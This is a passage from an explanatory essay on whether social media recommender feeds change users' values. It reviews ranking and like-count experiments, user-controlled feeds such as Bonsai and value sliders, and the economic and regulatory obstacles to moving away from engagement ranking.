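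Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a moderately more slanted list of videos has little effect on opinions in one sitting, partly because people already tend to pick videos they agree with. The small effect is less surprising given that the slant changed only 6 to 12 percent of choices on average, or about a quarter to half a choice for someone who chose four videos. Their method was able to detect persuasion, since the opening video itself could slightly shift moderates' opinions.

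The remaining experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that a feed draws people in by showing them increasingly extreme videos. Participants couldn't choose what to watch. Some saw minimum-wage videos that became more extreme, while others saw videos that stayed equally extreme. The two groups' opinions didn't differ afterwards. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had learned something new, but people can learn about the minimum wage without changing their opinions on it or their values.

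It may be easier to influence someone who has no settled view, and most American adults have already heard a lot about gun control. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with about 1,500 people, in which simple changes to how posts were sampled and ranked affected the beliefs participants formed.

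### Why the results differ

The Facebook and X experiments both found that switching ranking off left political attitudes unchanged, though the two are often contrasted. Only the X experiment also tested switching ranking on. We don't know what would have happened if Meta had done the same with people who had never used a ranked feed, and by 2020 there can't have been many such people on Facebook.

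The treatments also differed in content. Facebook's chronological feed contained more untrustworthy posts and fewer uncivil ones, and these changes could have pushed people's feelings in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the posts they expected to polarise people. This may be why their experiment changed feelings about the other party in a week, while seven weeks of X's own ranking did not.

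The results also depend on the platform and the period studied. In 2023 X's ranking promoted conservative posts to supporters of both parties, so its effects on both groups went in the same direction and showed up in the average. A feed that made left-wing users more left-wing and right-wing users more right-wing could change everyone's views without changing the average. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their results depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, and that companies can alter a ranking during an experiment without telling anyone. An experiment that began in 2021 can't rule out that YouTube radicalised people before it changed its recommendations in 2019.

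### Do likes teach people to be outraged?

Ranking experiments don't test Nguyen's claim that numbers such as likes can take over people's values, because they change what people see, not how others score what they post. Studies of how people respond to likes come closest to testing it.

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million of their tweets. The researchers trained software to recognise moral outrage, which they define as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. When people received twice as many likes and shares as usual for outraged tweets, they expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day they tweeted. If Ruth posted one outraged tweet a day and the likes and shares on those tweets doubled permanently, she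 would post roughly one extra outraged tweet every five to seven weeks.

People who had been tweeting for longer responded less to recent feedback, possibly because they had already done most of their learning, so the average effect may understate how much likes can influence new users. People in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, but likes affected them less. Brady and colleagues suggest that these users could see from their feeds that outrage was normal, so they relied less on likes to learn this.

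Logs can't show that the likes caused the outrage, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 120 people each. In the first, participants scrolled through a mock feed, then chose 30 times whether to post an outraged or a neutral tweet. Outraged tweets earned more likes, and people gradually chose them more often. Participants whose mock feed had been full of outrage chose outraged tweets from the start.

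This shows that likes can teach people what to post, but it is weak evidence of value capture because the researchers gave participants an incentive to collect likes. Participants could have pursued likes for that incentive without coming to value them. The Twitter data avoid this problem, since nobody told those users to seek likes, but they record only what people wrote. Brady and colleagues point out that people might express outrage without feeling it. In a later survey of Twitter users, Brady, Luo and colleagues found that readers thought people who tweeted were more outraged than those people reported being. Anyone who judges by the posts may therefore overestimate how much people have changed.

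Likes affect how often people post. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* found in four large datasets that people's posting followed the pattern seen in animals learning from rewards, and an experiment confirmed that changing the rate of likes changed how long people waited before posting. This is good evidence that likes form habits, but people can form a habit without changing their view of what is worth doing.

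Seeing what people choose when no likes are at stake would help show whether likes have changed their values. Suppose a researcher asks Ruth to pick three of her tennis club photographs for her own kitchen wall. If she picks the ones she would have picked before she joined the app, she has only learned what other people like. If she now prefers the ones that would do well online, and no longer cares much for the blurred picture of her friends laughing, the likes may have changed what she herself values in a photograph. A researcher could run this test with people randomly assigned to see like counts or not.

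### Hiding the numbers

Instagram began testing hidden like counts in Canada in May 2019, then extended the test to Ireland, Italy, Japan, Brazil, Australia and New Zealand (Fortune, 2019). The stated aim was to make the app less of a competition. The University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2026) cites research that found removing visible likes reduced loneliness and negative feelings among users. Instagram nevertheless left like counts visible by default and made hiding them optional.

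The artist Ben Grosser objects to Instagram's suggestion that like counts hadn't mattered much. Since 2012 he has released browser extensions that hide the numbers on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. In *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, he writes that people who use them report feeling less anxious, less competitive and less addicted. But these people sought out a tool to hide the numbers, so the numbers presumably bothered them more than they bother most people. The average effect of hiding the numbers across Instagram's users could be close to zero even if the reports from Grosser's users are accurate.

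We would expect people to feel better without like counts if the counts had captured their values, but also if they had never adopted likes as a goal and simply disliked coming last in public. Value capture is about what people pursue, so a study of loneliness and mood can't distinguish these explanations. A fully captured person might feel worse at first, as a runner might after losing a stopwatch. Hiding the counts also has a drawback. Karen North, a social media researcher at the University of Southern California, told Fortune that people use likes to see what is popular, and that hiding them takes away "the coming together of groups".

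In a different change, X stopped showing who had liked a post. If people had been withholding likes to protect their reputations, likes for controversial accounts should have risen. *When "Likers" Go Private* (2026) examined 154,122 posts and found no detectable rise. In a survey experiment with 203 users, participants said they would be slightly more willing to like such posts in private, but the average likelihood didn't change significantly. This is some evidence against the idea that an audience distorts every click. But it doesn't address value capture, which is a worry about people who receive likes rather than those who give them.

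### Slow change

Even a perfectly run short experiment can miss a slow change. If a feed shifted a value people hold by 0.02 standard deviations a month, the shift after seven weeks would be about 0.03, too small for the X experiment to have reliably detected. After five years at that rate, it would reach 1.2 standard deviations, and a random person with the feed would score higher than a random person without it about 80% of the time. But the shift might stop after a month, and the six-month experiment gives some reason to expect that effects level off, at least for feelings about political parties.

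Longer studies have other problems. Participants drop out, platforms change how they rank content, and participants' lives change for reasons unrelated to the platform. Very few companies would keep the same users on an outdated feed for five years for the sake of research.

### Change that everyone shares

An experiment on individuals compares people who live in the same society, so it misses any effect that feeds have on everyone. Suppose ranked feeds reward angry headlines, newspapers write more of them, and everyone becomes 5 degrees colder towards the other party, including people who never open an app. If using a ranked feed adds 1 more degree, the experiment would find an effect of 1 degree, although feeds had made their users 6 degrees colder.

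Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for all users, partly because people who post would have different incentives. That is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it. In a related analysis, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed made the whole debate less segregated, even though the X experiment had found no effect on individuals' polarisation. Without ranking, people spread their attention more evenly over accounts they already followed, instead of concentrating on those that similar users favoured. The result assumes that people would see only accounts they had already retweeted, and it concerns whom people pay attention to rather than what they care about.

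Researchers could better measure whether recommenders change people's values by assigning whole universities or towns to different feeds. This would capture effects that pass between friends and classmates, but not effects that pass through national newspapers.

### Large changes in a few people

An average rise of 2.11 degrees could mean that everyone warmed to the other party by about 2 degrees, or that one person in twenty warmed by 42 degrees and nobody else changed. The second would be a much more important finding about the people who changed.

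There is some evidence of such uneven effects. Mummalaneni et al. (2026) found that when users of a social media platform received additional engagement from others, most didn't significantly change their behaviour, but some spent much more time on the platform and posted much more. Nieman Lab describes an experiment in which the number of likes on posts about the pandemic affected people's policy preferences, but only among those who used Facebook or Twitter for more than an hour a day. Both findings fit the idea that numbers such as like counts strongly influence some people and have little effect on most. Neither establishes it, because heavy users may have been easier to influence before they joined.

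Liu and colleagues found no differences by age, education, interest in politics or use of YouTube, but they say they can't rule out a small and very susceptible group. If a feed transformed one person in 500, an experiment with 1,000 people in each group would include about two of them, too few to noticeably change the average. Among the more than 2.1 billion people who log in to YouTube each month, the same rate would be over four million people.

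## Recommenders that ask people what they want

A company can ask people what they would like to see without first knowing whether its feed changes their values. Several recommenders now include some form of this question. They differ in how the answer affects the ranking and in who decides how much it counts.

### Adding survey answers to the score

Some platforms predict whether people would say in a survey that a post was worth their time, much as YouTube predicts valued watchtime. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one response to complaints about engagement ranking.

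Suppose X added a term for the probability that Ruth would call a post worth her time, and predicted 0.6 for the essay on clay courts and 0.2 for the taunt. Without the term, the essay scores 0.27 and the taunt 0.36. If X gives the term a weight of 0.5, the essay ranks higher, by 0.57 to 0.46. If the weight is 0.1, the taunt still ranks higher, by 0.38 to 0.33. Ruth's opinion of each post is the same in both cases, so the weight X chooses determines which one ranks higher.

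When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets each person had rated highest, it contained less anger than Twitter's own. But their participants had rated every tweet in it, whereas a company has to predict nearly all the ratings from a small number of answers.

### Requests in the user's own words

Instagram's Your Algorithm lets people adjust the topics Instagram recommends to them. Bell (2026) reported in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that it reached the main feed in June 2026, but that people couldn't use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow.

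In October, Facebook introduced recommendation controls that accept requests in ordinary language. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that people can edit the list of topics Facebook predicts will interest them, or type what they want into a chatbot prompt, and their recommendations change immediately. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it.

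Trattner (2026) notes in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that Meta combines these requests with its existing signals. Ruth can therefore ask for less gossip, but Meta decides how much weight her request gets relative to her clicks. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, wants someone to test over time whether excluded topics come back early and whether "show less" makes a topic rarer.

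Users disagree about how well older controls work. El Malki and colleagues interviewed one person who had muted 30 keywords on the social network Bluesky and still saw politics there, but who found that pressing "not interested" worked well on Twitter. Another interviewee had repeatedly asked Twitter for less of something and noticed no difference.

### Building a feed from a description

El Malki and colleagues built their own system, Bonsai, at Princeton for Bluesky, which lets outsiders supply feeds. The user describes the feed they want, and a language model turns the description into suggested sources and rules, which the user can edit. The model then scores each post against the rules from 0 to 10. Posts of a kind the user strongly prefers get 8 to 10, posts they want less often get 1 or 2, and posts they never want get 0 and are removed. Bonsai orders the rest by relevance, recency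 and popularity, in a balance the user chooses.

Ruth's own clicks wouldn't affect such a feed. One participant was relieved to be able to like or reply to a post without worrying that doing so would bring more posts like it.

Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used Bonsai for a median of 11 days. Seven annotators then judged posts from 14 of the feeds against the users' written instructions. They rated 70 percent of the posts relevant or better and 16 percent irrelevant, and thought 7 percent should have been excluded. These figures measure how well the model followed the instructions, which isn't quite the same as how much people liked their feeds.

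Four participants worked hard on their feeds and thought it worthwhile, and five were happy with their first attempt and changed little. The other six were disappointed by their first feed, and either stopped using it or built another. Some preferences, such as a person's sense of humour, were hard to put into words. One participant wanted to see less about a political conflict for the sake of their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people had to live through it.

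### Sliders for values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave people a slider for each of Schwartz's 19 values, running from −1 (less of this) to 1 (more of this). A language model rates from 0 to 6 how strongly a post expresses each value. The software multiplies each rating by its slider setting and adds up the results to get the post's score. If Ruth sets caring to 1 and power to −1, a post about a coach who drives pupils home after dark might score 5, and a club chairman's boast might score −4.

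To test whether the sliders had a noticeable effect, the researchers showed people two feeds made from their own X posts, one ordered by values and one by X, and asked which was which. In the first experiment, the researchers ranked posts by a single value the person considered important, and 141 participants chose correctly 76.1 percent of the time. In a second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and chose correctly 63.4 percent of the time. The rate was 72.6 percent for those who moved one slider and 61.5 percent for those who moved more than one.

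Someone guessing would pick the right feed 50 percent of the time. If people who couldn't tell the feeds apart guessed, those who moved several sliders could recognise their own feed only about 23 percent of the time. People may also recognise their own feed without preferring it.

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) offered a much longer list of values. They took 145 from six published lists, dropped those that a language model couldn't identify in a single post, and merged those that usually appeared together. That left 78, including wisdom, humour and tolerance. When they checked 12 of the values, the model agreed with human annotators 81.2 percent of the time about whether a post expressed the value.

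Ten of the 12 people Kolluri and colleagues interviewed preferred the full library to the single list they had tried first, though practice may have helped. In a ten-minute experiment with 257 people, those who had only a short list that included equality gave it an average weight of 0.50, while those with all 78 values gave it 0.07. The researchers suggest that people with the full library could use more specific values instead, such as tolerance. This is plausible, but it also means that the sliders, much like clicks, record what people want from the options they are shown.

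Both systems rearrange posts that X has already selected. If X leaves out a quiet essay because few users similar to Ruth would engage with it, she can't add it to her feed by adjusting the sliders.

### When clicks contradict an instruction

In Trattner's main example, you spend two weeks reading about a disease because a friend may have it. Tests show that your friend doesn't, and you both stop thinking about it, but your feed keeps showing you posts about the disease. You can now tell some feeds to stop, which raises the question of what should happen if you then open another article about it.

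The software could follow the instruction, follow the more recent behaviour, or ask. Each rule works badly in some cases.

| What Ruth does | Instruction wins | Behaviour wins | Software asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans gossip at noon, then clicks on some at 11 p.m. | Gossip stays out | Gossip returns | She may say yes because she is tired |
| Pauses videos about an illness, then searches for it every night when her friend relapses | Helpful videos stay out until she lifts the pause | They return | They return if she wants them |
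| Asks for fewer disaster videos, then reads her local paper's report of a flood | Disaster videos stay rare | They return | She can explain that she only wanted local news |

How much a click should count depends on why people click on things they have asked not to see. Suppose, using invented figures, that a month after banning gossip, 80 percent of people still want the ban and 20 percent have changed their minds. Some gossip still reaches them through friends' links or posts the software has mislabelled. Those who still want the ban click on 30 percent of the gossip they see, because it is tempting, and those who have changed their minds click on 60 percent. If Ruth clicks on the first gossip post she sees, there is still a 67 percent chance that she wants the ban. The chance falls to 50 percent if she also clicks on the next one, and to 33 percent if she clicks on a third in a row.

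One click is a poor reason for a recommender to overrule what a user says she wants, but several might be a reason to ask her. They would be weaker evidence if they all came on one evening when she was tired.

Asking can also go wrong, because a company that earns more when Ruth says yes could ask every night until she does, and never ask whether she would like less of something she watches for hours. A decision to lift a ban could take effect the next day, like the time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. Facebook's follow-up questions come close to this third rule, but they are about why someone has just pressed a button, and they don't settle what happens when that person's later clicks contradict that choice.

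Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it. When a user makes a softer request to "show less", the recommender can still adjust its response to their behaviour, provided that the company makes this clear. A pause on recommended disaster videos shouldn't hide a newspaper that Ruth follows or stop her from searching for its coverage. The company should also explain what will replace the paused or removed recommendations.

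This is a sensible rule for explicit requests, because wrongly keeping gossip out is easier to correct than wrongly bringing it back. Ruth can lift the ban or search for gossip if she wants some, but if the software brings it back against her wishes, she has to repeat an instruction that has already failed. The rule relies on her remembering the ban, though, and someone who paused medical videos in March may not realise in May why she never sees any. An end date or an occasional reminder would help.

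### Control and explanation

Brown wants feeds to be controllable, so that people can act on desires they endorse, and explainable, so that people can understand themselves better. To give people more control, he suggests surveys, recommenders they can talk to, and "middleware", meaning ranking services from outside organisations that people could connect to their accounts. For example, a group of universities might run a service that favours reliable sources.

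Explanations would help people like Farah, who took posts that may have been chosen because of her neighbourhood as evidence about her character. Telling her that "users like you" engaged with them would have been useless without saying whether "like you" meant people who behave as she does or people who live nearby, and how much each counted. Brown acknowledges that companies can't yet give good explanations of their most complex models.

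Brown also sees that giving users control could make it harder for them to understand themselves. If Netflix and Spotify had shown Ellie House only what she asked for, she might never have seen the suggestions that made her think about her sexuality. Brown's solution is to include the software's inference in the question, for example by telling someone that they often engage with content popular with LGBTQ+ people and asking whether they would like more. That would preserve the chance of discovery, though it could also reveal something private to anyone else looking at the screen.

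Kolluri and colleagues' interviews offer some evidence that controls can prompt reflection. Many participants had no particular values in mind until they explored the list. One saw "obedient" on it, thought of "trad wife" videos, which promote traditional roles for wives, and decided "that's not for me".

### Refusing to be profiled

People may also want a feed that doesn't try to predict their interests. Trattner explains that Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines that the EU has classed as very large to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data automatically to predict things such as someone's interests. A chronological feed would be one way to comply. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them.

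Neither article gives people a general right to reset their recommendations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend complete and permanent resets, along with feedback controls that have lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission takes them into account when it assesses whether platforms are protecting minors as the Act requires.

Constantin reported that the law Australia was consulting on in September 2026 would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. A prompt could matter much more than a menu option, since many people never look for such options. Brown notes that users often see no value in existing controls, though he thinks they might be more interested in better ones.

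An opt-out still gives users only one choice, between a profiled feed and an unprofiled one. Ruth may want recommendations from strangers but no gossip, and she can't express that by choosing either feed. But a feed that follows her written requests needs a record of what she wants, so it may not appeal to someone who objects to being profiled.

### One more number in the sum

A serious objection to ranking posts by the values people report is that those values become numbers in a sum, just as clicks did. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues remark that engagement could be "one more weight in the calculation".

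If Ruth sets caring to 1 and pleasure to 0.5, a post that scores 6 for pleasure beats one that scores 2 for caring, by 3 points to 2. Her weights determine how much pleasure makes up for a lack of caring, just as X's formula determines how many likes equal a reply. The scores also miss distinctions that would matter to her. A post mocking people who look after their parents gets 0 for caring, the same as a tennis result, because the scale has no negative numbers. A critic who objected to describing Ruth as a function from items to numbers could say that this system still describes her that way and only gives the numbers nobler labels.

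A defender can accept this and reply that being asked has changed Ruth's relationship to the numbers. X's formula uses predictions of what she will do, and if they misrepresent her, she can do little except behave differently and hope the predictions change. With a slider she gives an instruction, and if she dislikes the result she can change it without persuading anyone that the software was wrong. Similarly, a pensioner who draws up her own budget is in a different position from one whose son works out the same figures and hands her the money each week.

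Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' formula would also work with weights inferred from past behaviour. If the inferred weights happened to match the ones Ruth would have chosen, her feed would be identical, but she would have no say over it if she changed her mind. Her say over the feed is also not a term in the sum. One of the lists that Kolluri and colleagues drew on included "control over your recommender" as a value, but they had to leave it out because no post can contain it.

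This reply is convincing only if Ruth can see how her answers affect her feed and her corrections last. People who moved several sliders could barely tell their own feed from X's, which would make it hard for them to notice or fix a mistake. The reply is also more convincing for Bonsai, where users choose the balance between relevance and popularity, than for Your Algorithm, where Meta decides how much a request counts. It is a better answer to the complaint about disrespect than to the complaint about what numbers leave out. Bonsai partly addresses the second complaint, because its "never show" rule removes a post whatever its other merits.

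### Who bears the cost

Giving up engagement ranking can substantially reduce how much people use a platform. El Malki and colleagues cite figures from Twitter and Meta. In 2021, a group of Twitter users kept on a chronological feed saw about 38 percent fewer posts and other items a day. In 2020, partly chronological feeds cut time spent by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. Feeds that ask people what they want might lose much less engagement, since they can still be personalised. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving anti-democratic posts down the feed had no measurable effect on engagement. But even small losses matter to a company of Meta's size, since one percent of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 would be about $650 million.

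Griffith, in *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, argues that the main obstacle is economic. Griffith built a recommendation page for a jobs website, using a simple method that suggested jobs viewed by people with similar interests. It worked well, and Griffith attributes this to employers paying for the site and wanting good matches as much as the job seekers did. A platform funded by advertising has no such reason to send people away satisfied. If a better feed shortened their visits, Griffith expects that managers would soon "balance" it with engagement again.

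Griffith's example suggests that a recommender can hurt revenue even when everyone wants good matches. The recommendation page earned nothing and drew people away from the search page, which did earn money, so it cost the company thousands of dollars a day. Charging users wouldn't necessarily solve this because, as Griffith points out, a dating app loses a subscriber whenever it finds someone a lasting partner.

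Meta introduced Your Algorithm, so platforms don't resist every control. They have good reason to ask Ruth which topics she likes, because the answer may keep her watching longer, but less reason to let her reduce the weight on her predicted replies or to ask whether she would rather go to bed. Instagram's controls fit this pattern because they didn't let people ask for more posts from accounts they follow, though Instagram may have had other reasons.

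These recommenders also require effort from users. One Bonsai participant went back to an ordinary feed of followed accounts because the tool, though it could save time, also took time to use. People who post would lose part of their audience if they depend on clicks that their readers regret.

A law that covered every platform would remove one reason for holding back, because no company would lose viewers to a rival that had kept its old feed. Total viewing could still fall, but Constantin writes that the legislators behind Australia's bill regard engagement and time spent as the harm, so they may partly want the losses Mosseri warns of. Even with such a law, a control does nothing for people who never use it, and Trattner accepts that they will still need safe defaults.
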